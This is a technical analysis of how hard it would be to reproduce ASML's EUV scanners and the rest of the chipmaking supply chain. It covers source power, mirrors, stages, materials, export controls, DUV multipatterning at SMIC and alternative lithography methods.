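P_laser is the laser power that hits the tin, CE the share of it converted to EUV light, and r the share of power held in reserve to control the dose. The collector covers about 80% of the hemisphere it faces and reflects about 50% of that light, and about 75% gets through the hydrogen. In 2011 the laser delivered 8 kW to the tin, with 0.8% conversion and a 45% reserve. The formula gives 11 W for those values, and Cymer's sources actually delivered up to 10 W. With 20 kW, 5% conversion and a 30% reserve, it gives 210 W, the power Cymer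 demonstrated in late 2015 and early 2016. Between the two cases, conversion rose about sixfold and laser power two and a half times.

The latest production figure for EUV source power is 600 W, on High-NA scanners, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

| Year | Power | Where and how measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 10 W | Intermediate focus, in ASML's demonstration machines | Tom's Hardware |
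| 2010 | 1 W | First prototype with a laser source; ASML gives no measuring point | ASML |
| 2011 | Up to 10 W | Intermediate focus, with dose control, at several customers | Fomenkov and colleagues |
| 2012 | 11 W; 20 W | 11 W while exposing wafers; Cymer rated its fielded sources at 20 W | Tom's Hardware, Farrar and colleagues |
| 2013 | 50 W | Intermediate focus, with dose control, in a development source | Fomenkov and colleagues |
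| From 2014 | 40 W, later 100 W | Intermediate focus, with dose control, including at customers | Fomenkov and colleagues |
| 2015–16 | 210 W | Intermediate focus, for one hour, in a modified source | Fomenkov and colleagues |
| 2018 | 250 W | Production machines, at 125 wafers an hour | ASML |
| 2022 | 500 W | Prototype source | ASML |
| 2025 | 1,000 W | Laboratory demonstration, at the light source | ASML, heise online |
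| 2026 | 600 W | Sources on High-NA scanners | Bits&Chips |

The 2007 source was stronger than the 2010 source because it used an electric discharge through the tin rather than a laser. That design was easier to start with, but it could not shed enough heat to reach high power. ASML's choice of the laser method therefore meant some years of lower output.

ASML's light sources take two to five years to get from a working version to customers, even though ASML already has a scanner to put them into. It had 210 W in the laboratory by early 2016 and 250 W in production machines in 2018. It had a 500 W prototype in 2022 and was selling 600 W sources by 2026. It expects to sell scanners with the 1,000 W source around 2030. Newcomers are much earlier in the process. A Chinese start-up claimed 15 W in October 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware that was probably measured at the plasma.

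### The most accurate mirrors

A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. If six projection mirrors each have a typical error h, and the errors are independent, the combined error is

σ = 2h√6

The share of light that still lands where it should is roughly e^(−(2πσ/λ)²), where λ is the wavelength. That share is only 27% with h at 0.5 nanometres, but 99.8% with h at 0.02 nanometres. *High NA EUV optics* (Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues, 2021) gives the accuracy that High-NA mirrors require as about 0.02 nanometres, which is about a tenth of the width of a silicon atom.

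Zeiss grinds and polishes the glass, then uses a beam of ions to remove the last errors a few atoms at a time. After each round, it measures the surface to decide where to remove more. In June 2021 the team reported errors below 0.5 nanometres. A year later, Bihr (2022) reported that the first mirrors had met the final specification after several rounds of polishing. Each High-NA mirror takes about a year to make, according to Zeiss's *More light for more details*.

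No one can polish a mirror more accurately than they can measure it, so reproducing the mirrors also requires building a machine that can measure them. Zeiss, with ASML's help, had to invent one for High-NA mirrors. It weighs about 150 tons and stands in a vacuum chamber five metres wide and ten metres long. Zeiss calls it the most complex machine it has ever built.

The coating needs similar care. Each pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, and a 1% error in thickness shifts the reflected wavelength by 1%, which is half the width of the 2% band that the scanner uses. Since the light reflects eleven times, all the mirrors must reflect the same wavelength best, and a mirror that is slightly off reduces the light in every exposure. A few specialists besides Zeiss do this work. One is optiX fab in Jena, whose chief executive says in Bühler's *optiX fab* that it controls thickness to a few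 picometres, or thousandths of a nanometre.

Zeiss dates its EUV work from a workshop in 1995. Its first prototype optics followed in 2010 and its first series-produced set in 2012, 17 years after the workshop. The illumination and projection optics of a standard scanner contain more than 35,000 parts, and about 2,000 of Zeiss SMT's employees work on the High-NA version alone. One excellent mirror would be a good sign, but a rival would still have to produce a complete set that images correctly once assembled, and then more sets that match it.

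### Moving the wafer and the mask

The projection mirrors can image only a thin curved strip at a time, so the stages sweep the mask and wafer through the beam. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues put the time for one field at about a tenth of a second, or 5,000 pulses of light. A full field is 33 mm long, so the wafer moves at about 0.33 metres a second. The mask's pattern is four times larger, so the mask moves at about 1.3 metres a second. At these speeds, a timing error of three nanoseconds between the stages would move the image by one nanometre.

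Chipmakers judge the stages by overlay, which is how precisely each layer lines up with the one below. ASML's next standard scanner, due in 2027, should align its patterns to within 0.8 nanometres of those printed on another machine of the same type. Chipmakers need this because a wafer rarely returns to the same scanner for every layer.

The vacuum makes this harder. Air bearings would leak air into the chamber, so ASML floats the stages on magnetic fields. There is also almost no gas to carry heat away. A 300 mm silicon wafer grows by a nanometre when it warms by about a thousandth of a degree, and the mask absorbs at least 15 W of the 50 W that reaches it, so the scanner has to predict how both will expand and adjust the image as it prints. Zeiss also makes mirror blocks, stiff structures that keep the mask and wafer aligned to less than a nanometre.

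Stages are probably the easiest of the main parts for an experienced company to reproduce. ASML built on decades of work on DUV scanners, whose stages need similar accuracy, and Nikon has the same kind of experience. A project without that experience would have to learn precise motion and vacuum engineering at the same time. To prove that its stages work, a company would have to keep overlay below a nanometre, day after day, on wafers from two separate machines.

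### The software that keeps everything aligned

An ASML scanner has more than 100,000 sensors and actuators that its software has to coordinate. The fastest controls keep the laser aimed at the droplets and the dose steady. Others synchronise the stages, keep the wafer in focus and correct for the mirrors warming up. Slower controls use measurements from earlier wafers to correct the next ones.

Output depends heavily on these controls. In Cymer's 2012 tests, a person synchronised the laser and droplets by hand, and the source produced 90 W while firing in short bursts. When it fired for more of the time, the power fell to 60 W because the laser and droplets drifted out of step. The team that reached 250 W in 2017 gave part of the credit to "putting the right controls in place", according to Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017).

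A newcomer could write much of this software early and test it on simulated machines. ASML has the advantage of data from its working scanners, which covers faults no designer thought to simulate. The newcomer's software would have to run the machine at full power without people correcting it, and recover by itself from common faults.

### Why finished parts don't make a scanner

A change to one part usually forces changes to others. ASML's 1,000 W source needs a third laser pulse, a new droplet generator and a new way to remove the extra debris it produces. Tom's Hardware reports that, for the same machine, ASML is developing faster stages and projection optics that transmit more light. A newcomer would face these dependencies in every part at once, while most of its designs were still changing.

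Some problems appear only when the EUV light is on. ASML fills the scanner with hydrogen at about 5 pascals, a twenty-thousandth of normal air pressure, to keep the mirrors clean. The light turns this hydrogen into plasma, which attacks nearby materials and can carry contamination to the mask. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues explain that the plasma builds up because pulses arrive every 20 millionths of a second, before the plasma from the previous pulse has faded. Laboratory sources often emit a different mix of wavelengths from a scanner's, so a component could pass its laboratory tests and still release contamination in the finished machine.

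Assembly is slow because each step depends on the one before. Zeiss glues each mirror into its mount, tests how the module vibrates, fits the modules into a frame, installs the sensors that measure their positions and then aligns the whole system. It also cleans the parts and checks them for leaks. If a newcomer found a fault in a High-NA mirror at this stage, making a new one could take another year.

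The scanner also has to keep running, and a failure in any main part can stop it. If ten main parts each worked 99% of the time, the whole machine would work only about 90% of the time. In 2012 Cymer's light sources alone were available about 70% of the time. A droplet generator held only about a week's supply of tin, and each replacement stopped the machine. *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing* (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, 2021) reported 92% availability for the latest 250 W sources. That improvement took nine years, with dozens of machines in customers' fabs.

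A scanner's reliability also depends partly on the people who support it. ASML supports its customers around the clock, and each shift gives the next a report on problems from the last 12 hours. Engineers at or near the customer's site solve about 95% of these problems, and specialists in particular modules, such as the stages, can help with others. A newcomer would have to train this workforce on its own machines, the first of which would have the most faults.

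### Which parts can a newcomer develop at the same time?

Most of the early work can overlap. By 2012, Cymer had built ten complete sources and kept four in its factory, where separate teams worked on power, lifetime and reliability. It tested them by simulating the demands of a scanner. Zeiss developed its measuring machine alongside the High-NA mirrors and fitted aluminium dummies into the mirror modules. ASML's early scanners could use either type of light source, so work on the rest of the machine could continue while the source makers competed.

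| Part | Supplier and its record | What a newcomer can test separately | What has to wait for a complete machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer: 1997 to 2018 for 250 W | Power and dose, with a scanner simulator | Months of running in a fab |
| Drive laser | TRUMPF: the laser's output rose from 17 kW to about 30 kW between 2012 and 2015 | Power and pulse shape | Little, once it has fired at real droplets |
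| Collector | Zeiss: from hours to weeks of life after 2011 | Coatings and cleaning, in a test source | Lifetime at the final power |
| Mirrors | Zeiss: 1995 to 2012 for the first series | Shape and reflectivity of each mirror | Image quality under full heat |
| Stages | ASML, with experience from DUV scanners | Speed and accuracy, in a vacuum chamber | Overlay on printed wafers |
| Software | ASML, still improving | Most control loops, in simulation | Faults that arise between parts |

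A few steps still have to happen in order. Zeiss had to be able to measure the mirrors before it could finish them, and developers have to choose a plasma before they can test how long a collector lasts. Reliability work on the whole scanner comes last. More money buys more test stands and duplicate teams, but it doesn't remove these dependencies.

The previous section estimated that a follower would need 12 to 18 years if it could buy its parts from experienced suppliers. Reproducing the parts at the same time need not take longer, provided that the source and the mirrors are ready when the scanner needs them, about nine years after the start. The estimate uses nine years because ASML took that long from beginning its prototype to shipping a pre-production machine. Zeiss took 15 years from its first workshop to its prototype optics, and Cymer took about 13 years from its early research to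 its first sources at customers. Both had to discover which designs would work, whereas a follower would already know. The mirrors are the greater risk, because a newcomer would first have to build the machine to measure them, and each year the mirrors took beyond nine would add a year to the total.

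## Which other tools and materials would have to be reproduced?

A project that copied ASML's scanner would still lack most of the equipment in a fab. SEMI sorts chipmaking equipment into 20 categories, and scanners share one with the machines that write masks. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous web book, estimates that lithography accounts for about 36% of fabs' spending on production tools, deposition 25%, etching 20%, and inspection and measurement 12–15%. TechInsights' *Solid CSUB Rebound* (2025) lists the five largest toolmakers as ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Of these, only ASML makes scanners.

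The table ranks the other tools and materials from hardest to easiest to replace. An item ranks higher if few firms can supply a leading-edge fab, if newcomers took long to catch up, or if a fab cannot work around a shortage. The catch-up times are not directly comparable, because some end at a first sale and others at a product that leading-edge fabs accept.

| Rank | Item | Main suppliers | Best evidence on time |
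|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | 14 years (AGC) |
| 2 | Wafer inspection and measurement | KLA | No newcomer has caught up |
| 3 | EUV mask writers and mask inspection | IMS, NuFlare; Lasertec | Chipmakers began EUV production with older methods |
| 4 | Atomic layer deposition and the finest etching | ASM International, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research, Applied Materials | 20 years to win 5% of the etching market, without the finest features (AMEC) |
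| 5 | EUV photoresist and the tracks that apply it | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu; Tokyo Electron, SCREEN | About 3 years for one resist (Dongjin Semichem) |
| 6 | Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | About 4 years, for 14 nm and older (Huawei) |
| 7 | Polishing, cleaning and ion implantation tools | Several firms for each | 10 years to win about 10% of the polishing market (Hwatsing) |
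| 8 | Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and three others | About 4 years to first volume sales (Zing) |
| 9 | High-purity gases and wet chemicals | Varies by chemical | Under a year for hydrogen fluoride gas (SK Materials) |

### Masks

An EUV mask begins as a blank, a plate of glass that hardly expands when it warms. The blank maker gives the plate the same kind of reflective coating as the scanner's mirrors and adds a film that absorbs EUV light. The mask maker then cuts the circuit pattern into the film. Even a particle or pit hidden under the coating distorts the reflected light.

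Mask blanks have to be nearly perfect because they are so large. The scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold, so a full field of 26 by 33 mm takes up 137 cm² of the mask. At 0.01 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula for chips gives 92% for an 800 mm² die but only 25% for a blank. Mask makers can still use some defective blanks by shifting the pattern until the absorbing film covers the defects, but this works only when there are few of them.

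Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all EUV mask blanks. AGC, one of the world's largest glassmakers, started its research in 2003 and began production in 2017. Blanks rank first because every EUV layer needs its own mask and blanks have no substitute.

The mask maker draws the pattern with a beam of electrons. According to Lin, two Japanese firms, JEOL and NuFlare, have 91% of the market for electron-beam writing tools. A single-beam tool draws the shapes one after another and can take days to finish a complicated mask. IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company that Intel bought in 2015, sells a tool that uses about 262,000 beams at once and finishes in roughly ten hours. NuFlare has also developed a multi-beam tool.

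Mask inspection works best with EUV light, because longer wavelengths miss some defects under the coating. Lasertec, a Japanese company, has a near-monopoly in machines that inspect patterned masks this way. It launched its first in 2019, the year the first EUV-made products went on sale, so chipmakers had to develop their processes without it. They inspected masks with DUV light or electron beams, or printed a test wafer and looked for faults that repeated in every field. A newcomer could do the same while it developed its own machine, and it could write its first masks with a single electron beam. These substitutes would add time to every new chip design.

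### Inspecting the wafer

KLA, an American company, dominates the market for tools that inspect and measure wafers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts its share at 73.8% in 2025, up from 72.6% in 2024. The University of Iowa's student-run Henry Fund (2026) gives about 60%, probably because it defines the market more broadly. It sees no credible competitor of similar size. Inspection and measurement brought in about $11 billion of KLA's $12.2 billion in revenue in fiscal 2025.

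Finding a 20 nm particle on a 300 mm wafer is like finding a pea in a circle 100 km across. An inspection tool also has to separate harmful defects from harmless variation, and toolmakers use images from customers' wafers to improve the software that does this. A newcomer has no such images until a fab runs its machines.

Weak inspection would also delay the rest of the project. Engineers cannot trace defects they cannot see, so every etching or deposition tool would take longer to perfect. China's chipmakers still depend on foreign vendors for high-end inspection, although they have had strong reason to replace KLA since October 2022, when new US export controls led it to withdraw staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker.

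### Etching, deposition and the simpler tools

Atomic layer deposition, the most precise deposition method, involves letting one gas into the chamber, pumping it out and letting in a second gas that reacts with what the first left on the surface. Each cycle adds about a tenth of a nanometre, so a 3 nm film takes around 30 cycles. The method coats the walls of deep, narrow holes evenly, as the newest transistors and memory capacitors require. Chinese firms held less than 1% of the atomic layer deposition market in 2024, according to CSET.

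Chinese toolmakers have done better where films can be thicker. Between 2019 and 2024, the state-backed firm NAURA went from 1% to 10% of the market for physical vapour deposition tools, which knock atoms off a solid target onto the wafer. American firms still had 86%.

Few companies can do one of the etching steps for 2 nm chips, in which the etcher must work sideways to remove silicon-germanium from between the thin silicon sheets that the gate will surround, without thinning the sheets. Envalith, an investor-analysis site, puts Tokyo Electron's share of the market for this kind of etching at 100%.

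AMEC, a Chinese company founded in 2004, is the best-documented newcomer in etching. Lin reports that TSMC used AMEC's machines at 7 nm and 5 nm, though not for the finest features. By 2024 AMEC had about 5% of a dry-etching market worth $18.5 billion. It had to win customers who could already buy proven tools. A project building tools for its own fab would not have to win customers, so AMEC's 20 years probably overstate the time it would need.

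Polishing tools are simpler. China's main maker, Hwatsing, grew out of research that Tsinghua University began in 2000. The university's holding company and the city of Tianjin founded it in 2013. China's share of the polishing tool market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, and nearly all of that gain came from Hwatsing. CSET cautions against judging what a company's tools can do by its market share, which is a lagging measure. Still, Hwatsing says that SMIC and CXMT, among others, use its machines in production.

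Ion implanters and cleaning tools each have several makers. GII Research lists Applied Materials and Axcelis as the only companies with a full range of implanters, with Sumitomo Heavy Industries and Nissin also in the market. It lists a dozen makers of cleaning tools, including Korean and Chinese firms, although SCREEN and Tokyo Electron held a combined 72% share in Lin's data.

Resist tracks have far fewer makers. Envalith puts Tokyo Electron's share at 91% in 2025, and Lin names SCREEN as the only other maker of tracks for EUV and advanced DUV. A track is connected to the scanner and must keep pace with it, so a poor one would leave the most expensive machine in the fab idle.

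### Japan's controls of 2019

Japan's dispute with South Korea is the clearest example of a supplier country restricting chip materials. On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced tighter controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. The controls took effect three days later (EY, 2019). Hydrogen fluoride is used to etch and clean wafers, and fluorinated polyimide is used mainly in displays. Exporters that had held bulk licences had to apply for a licence for each contract and state the end user and the product's specification.

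South Korea looked very exposed to Japanese suppliers. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu controlled roughly 90% of EUV photoresist. Two other Japanese companies, Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical, shared the world market for high-purity hydrogen fluoride, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*.

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compares Japan's monthly exports of these materials to South Korea from 2017 to 2021 with its exports of other products and to other countries. The controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 87.9% in value and 97.5% in quantity, so the price per kilogram rose almost fivefold, perhaps because Japan still licensed mainly the purest grades. Exports of the other two materials did not fall.

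Among photoresists, Japan had restricted only those for EUV, and it soon relaxed the rules. *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019) reported that in December 2019 Japan allowed three-year bulk licences for some resist sales. Approvals for liquid hydrogen fluoride took longer. Stella Chemifa received its first in November 2019, and Morita received one in 2020.

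South Korean chip production did not collapse after Japan imposed export controls. Makioka and Zhang find that Korean firms' domestic production rose. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride rose by 281.5% from the United States and by 144.2% from Taiwan. Some of the American supply may have come from Japan, since Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States almost doubled.

Imports of the other two materials from Belgium rose more than fivefold, but this did little to reduce dependence on Japanese companies. Samsung was buying resist from a Belgian joint venture between JSR and imec. Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers* noted that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo could also supply resist from its plant in South Korea.

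South Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride much faster than Japanese resist. SK Materials began producing the gas at 99.999% purity in June 2020, less than a year after the controls. A new supplier of hydrogen fluoride has to purify a single compound, while a new supplier of resist has to develop its own version of a secret mixture and tune it to the customer's process. ETNews, a Korean newspaper, reported in 2022 that dependence on Japan for EUV resist had fallen from as much as 90% to below 50%, and that Samsung had put a resist from the Korean company Dongjin Semichem into mass production.

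Progress was slower for photoresists as a whole. South Korea still depended on Japan for about 70% of them when Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. Japanese resist kept arriving while the controls were in place, so a complete embargo would have been much harder to withstand.

### How long a new material takes to qualify

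Chipmakers rarely publish how long they test a new material. The Machine Behind AI says that switching resist suppliers at a leading-edge fab can take two to three years. The source is weak, but Dongjin's resist took a similar time to reach mass production, about three years after the controls began, and those three years included much of the development work.

The tests take this long because a bad material can ruin wafers before anyone notices. In early 2019 TSMC lost about half a billion dollars after using a faulty batch of resist from an established supplier, according to Wccftech. Contamination can also come from the containers, the pipes or the tool itself, as Vazhaeparambil explained to a SEMI conference, so engineers may have to rule out several causes for one defect. The American supplier Entegris tells investors, in a filing reproduced by Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*,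 that switching away from its products may put its customers' yields at risk.

The highest published estimate is 15 years, which SEMI gives for replacing PFAS, a family of fluorine compounds that fabs use in resists, seals and many other places. This figure is best treated as an upper limit, because SEMI was arguing against restrictions on PFAS in Europe and the change would affect suppliers at every level.

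The number of materials matters as much as the time needed to qualify each one. If each of the 500 specialised chemicals that some chips need took two years to qualify, and a fab could test 100 at a time, qualifying them all would take ten years. Changing many at once also makes it hard to tell which one caused a fault.

A new fab could avoid much of this by developing its process with its own materials from the start, since it would have no working process to protect. But its engineers would then have to look for faults in the tools, the recipe and the materials at the same time. Buying foreign materials first and replacing them one by one would be safer but slower, and the fab could not rely on a stockpile of resist in the meantime, because resist usually keeps for less than a year.

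### Design software, wafers and gases

Design software turns a description of a circuit into a layout and checks that the fab can make it. In Lin's data, American firms supplied 96% of this software. For each new process, the fab has to measure its transistors and give the software accurate models of them. A project with its own process would have to do this even if it licensed the software.

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, lost access to American design software after the United States sanctioned it in 2019. In March 2023 it said that it and its Chinese partners had built design tools for 14 nm and older processes. Software for 3 nm or 2 nm is much harder to write, but developers don't need a factory to write it, and existing designs can still be manufactured in the meantime.

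Silicon wafers are hard to make. The manufacturer pulls a single crystal from molten silicon, slices it and polishes each slice until it is almost perfectly flat. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped plants that made about a quarter of the world's wafers, by industry estimates, and chipmakers got by on stocks and supplies from other plants. Zing Semiconductor, founded in Shanghai in 2014, began selling 300 mm wafers in volume about four years later, but leading-edge fabs still buy mainly from the five established suppliers.

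Neon shows how quickly chipmakers can find new suppliers of a simple gas. The lasers in DUV scanners need neon, and two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the world's chip-grade supply until Russia's invasion stopped them in 2022. Prices jumped, but fabs kept running on their stocks. By that October, SK hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from South Korean producers.

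## Can leading-edge chips be made without ASML's EUV machines?

A project that could not buy EUV scanners or spend 12 to 18 years copying them could extend the older DUV method to denser chips, or try a form of lithography that no fab yet uses for advanced logic. DUV already works for 7 nm chips and slightly denser ones, but no company has made 3 nm or 2 nm chips in volume without EUV. ASML also makes most of the best DUV scanners, so a fab that extends DUV still depends on ASML.

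### How DUV prints lines finer than its limit

Engineers describe a repeating pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The finest pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is

pitch = 2kλ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA the numerical aperture and k a number that depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV scanners have an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.28, a practical value, their 193 nm light gives a pitch of 80 nm. The lowest wiring in a 7 nm chip needs about half that.

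One solution is to split the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the lines in between. The second set of lines has to land midway between the first. If it lands 3 nm off, one gap grows by 3 nm and the next shrinks by 3 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids that error for the lines themselves. The fab prints temporary lines at an 80 nm pitch and coats them with a thin, even film. An etching tool then removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of each line. When the fab dissolves the temporary lines, two thin walls remain for each one, at a pitch of 40 nm. Repeating the steps with those walls as the temporary lines halves the pitch again, and is called quadruple patterning. The walls form closed loops, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires.

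### What the extra steps cost

Three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more, according to the industry rule of thumb that lithography expert Chris Mack gives in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. By that rule, the 34 DUV steps in ASML's estimate for a 7 nm chip cost about a quarter more than the nine EUV steps that could replace them. DUV's cost disadvantage grows at finer pitches.

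Each extra exposure also requires more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. If each of the 25 additional steps took a day, every wafer would spend 25 more days in the fab, including the test wafers in each learning cycle. If each step ruined 1% of the dies, the wafer would lose 22% of them. Alignment errors also add up. Designers can tolerate them by leaving more space around each feature, but this makes the die larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

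### What SMIC has made with DUV

TSMC's first 7 nm process, in 2018, used only DUV, so SMIC was following a known method when it began shipping 7 nm chips in 2022. The second version of SMIC's process, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified a third version, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found it well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell.

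*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown, has the most detailed independent measurements. It compares the Kirin with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a later version of its 7 nm process. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for N6. SMIC's lowest wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which needs quadruple patterning, while TSMC's has a pitch of about 40 nm and needs only double patterning. SMIC also saved area by placing contacts directly above the transistors' active regions, which N6 does not do.

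TSMC's N3P process, used for NVIDIA's Rubin, fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre, and SMIC's fits about half as many. Density is a better guide here than wiring pitch. SMIC's 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors, but Intel supplies power from the back of the chip, so its front wiring can be looser.

The larger loss is in power efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 W rather than 4.5 W, so it does 5.4 times as much work per watt. Apple's newer core designs explain part of this gap. But even Apple's M1 core from 2020, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power.

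Other Chinese fabs may soon use these methods. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, on the government's instructions.

### What yield SMIC gets

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates for its 5nm-class chips range from below 20% to 70%. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes a TD Cowen analyst who believed in 2025 that SMIC's "5.5nm" pilot line yielded below 20%. A press report reposted on the SemiWiki forum, *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, put the expected yield at about 30% and the price at 50% above TSMC's. Wccftech doubted a Chinese tipster's claim that the yield was as high as 70%. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, gave no figure but expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wiring.

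Production volume helps narrow the range. Huawei's current AI accelerator, the Ascend 950, uses two N+3 dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of them in 2026, which requires more than two million dies. By the simple yield formula, a 20% yield on the 140 mm² Kirin implies only 1% on an Ascend die. At that yield, SMIC would have to start about 124,000 wafers a month for this one product. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* gives SMIC's total shipments, which come to about 430,000 wafers of 300 mm a month across all its processes, most of which are old.

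If the production estimate is right, a 20% yield in 2026 is therefore hard to believe. A 30% yield would require about 39,000 wafers a month, and a 70% yield only 3,500. Huawei can also sell dies with some faulty circuits switched off, so the true yield could be lower than these figures imply.

### How much further DUV can go

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, and that the one after that could reach 164 million. Each step would need quadruple patterning on more layers or new ways to wire the chip from the back. Mack doubts that making 3 nm or 2 nm chips without EUV would ever be profitable, though a state might accept the loss. Memory is easier to make without EUV because its patterns repeat, but even Micron, which long relied on DUV alone, has moved to EUV for its newest DRAM.

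Chinese researchers have used DUV lithography to make working transistors of the type used at 3 nm and below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*. They did not disclose the transistors' dimensions, so the result gives little indication of how densely a fab could pack them.

Huawei's other approach, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack two dies face to face. Huawei says this raised density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre of chip footprint. Independent testers opened the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in the autumn. They found that the lower die holds mostly cache and input and output circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. Huawei also claims that the design cuts power by 41% to 66% at equal performance,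 but this has not been independently confirmed.

Stacking is harder with the large dies used in AI accelerators. If a 137 mm² phone die yields 70%, about half of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks of two 800 mm² dies would work, according to Epoch AI. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend AI chip for 2030.

### Light from particle accelerators

A free-electron laser could replace the tin plasma in an EUV scanner. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets with alternating poles, which makes them wiggle and emit light. The wavelength is

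λ = (λ_u / 2γ²)(1 + K²/2)

where λ_u is the distance over which the magnets repeat, K measures their strength and γ is the electrons' energy divided by their energy at rest. With magnets that repeat every 2 cm and K at 1, electrons of about 540 million electronvolts give 13.5 nm light. As the light builds up, it pushes the electrons into thin slices one wavelength apart. The slices then radiate in step, which makes the light far stronger.

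Such a source produces no tin debris, and a more powerful electron beam can give more light. It typically turns only about a thousandth of the beam's energy into light, so a kilowatt of EUV needs a beam of about a megawatt, and recovering energy from the used beam is essential. The American start-up xLight plans to connect its source to ASML's scanners. If it succeeds, its source would replace Cymer's and TRUMPF's parts, but chipmakers would still depend on Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's stages.

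Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing propose using a storage ring as the light source, in which the same electrons circulate and emit light on every turn. Their method, steady-state microbunching, uses a laser to keep the electrons in slices thinner than the wavelength of the light they emit. Keeping them that way for millions of turns is still an unsolved problem. China's main EUV prototype uses a different source, and Asia Times reports that two Chinese teams are developing sources based on tin.

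### X-rays, stamps and electron beams

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light but are hard to focus, so earlier X-ray machines placed the mask just above the wafer and cast its shadow. The shadow blurs by roughly √(λg), where λ is the wavelength and g is the gap between the mask and the wafer. With 1 nm X-rays and a gap of 10 micrometres, the blur is 100 nm. Features of 12 nm would need a gap of about 0.14 micrometres, which is too small to keep safely across a moving wafer. The American start-up Substrate says it has solved X-ray lithography but has published little about its optics.

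Nanoimprint, which Canon sells, uses no lens. The machine jets droplets of liquid resist onto the wafer, presses a patterned quartz template into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template away. A trapped particle or bubble ruins the pattern and can damage the template. The template's features are the same size as the chip's, so its errors print at full size, whereas a scanner shrinks mask errors fourfold.

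Electron beams can write a pattern on a wafer without a mask, but they are slow. At the speed of the multi-beam tool that writes EUV masks, a 300 mm wafer would take 52 hours per layer. A fab starting 10,000 wafers a month, with 25 such layers on each, would need about 18,000 machines. Faster resists would help, but not by the factor of thousands required. The Dutch company Mapper tried to build a tool for writing wafers with many beams and went bankrupt in 2018. Electron beams remain useful for test chips, where avoiding a mask saves more time than slow writing adds.

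| Method | Demonstrated | Claimed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Free-electron laser (xLight) | Research machines make EUV light at low average power; an American one reached 14 kW in the infrared in 2006 | One source for up to 20 scanners; first wafers by 2028 |
| Microbunching (Tsinghua) | In a 2021 experiment in Berlin, slices survived one turn of a ring, at a wavelength of 1,064 nm | About 1 kW of EUV light |
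| X-ray lithography (Substrate) | The company's own images of 12 nm features, from 2025 | Chips from its own fab in 2028, at a tenth of the expected wafer cost |
| Nanoimprint (Canon) | A machine delivered to a Texas research consortium in 2024 | 14 nm lines, which Canon equates with 5 nm chips |
| Electron-beam writing | Laboratories write features below 10 nm | Uses in test chips and small batches |

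Nanoimprint is the closest to being used in a fab, because customers can buy the machine. The two accelerator light sources are the furthest away, because each must reach full EUV power before anyone can start connecting it to a scanner.

### Can more chips make up for worse ones?

An actor limited to DUV could build more accelerators and supply them with more electricity. Epoch AI lists NVIDIA's B300, the strongest accelerator of the Blackwell generation, at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and the Ascend 950 at two quadrillion. Matching a cluster of 100,000 B300s therefore takes 675,000 Ascend 950s.

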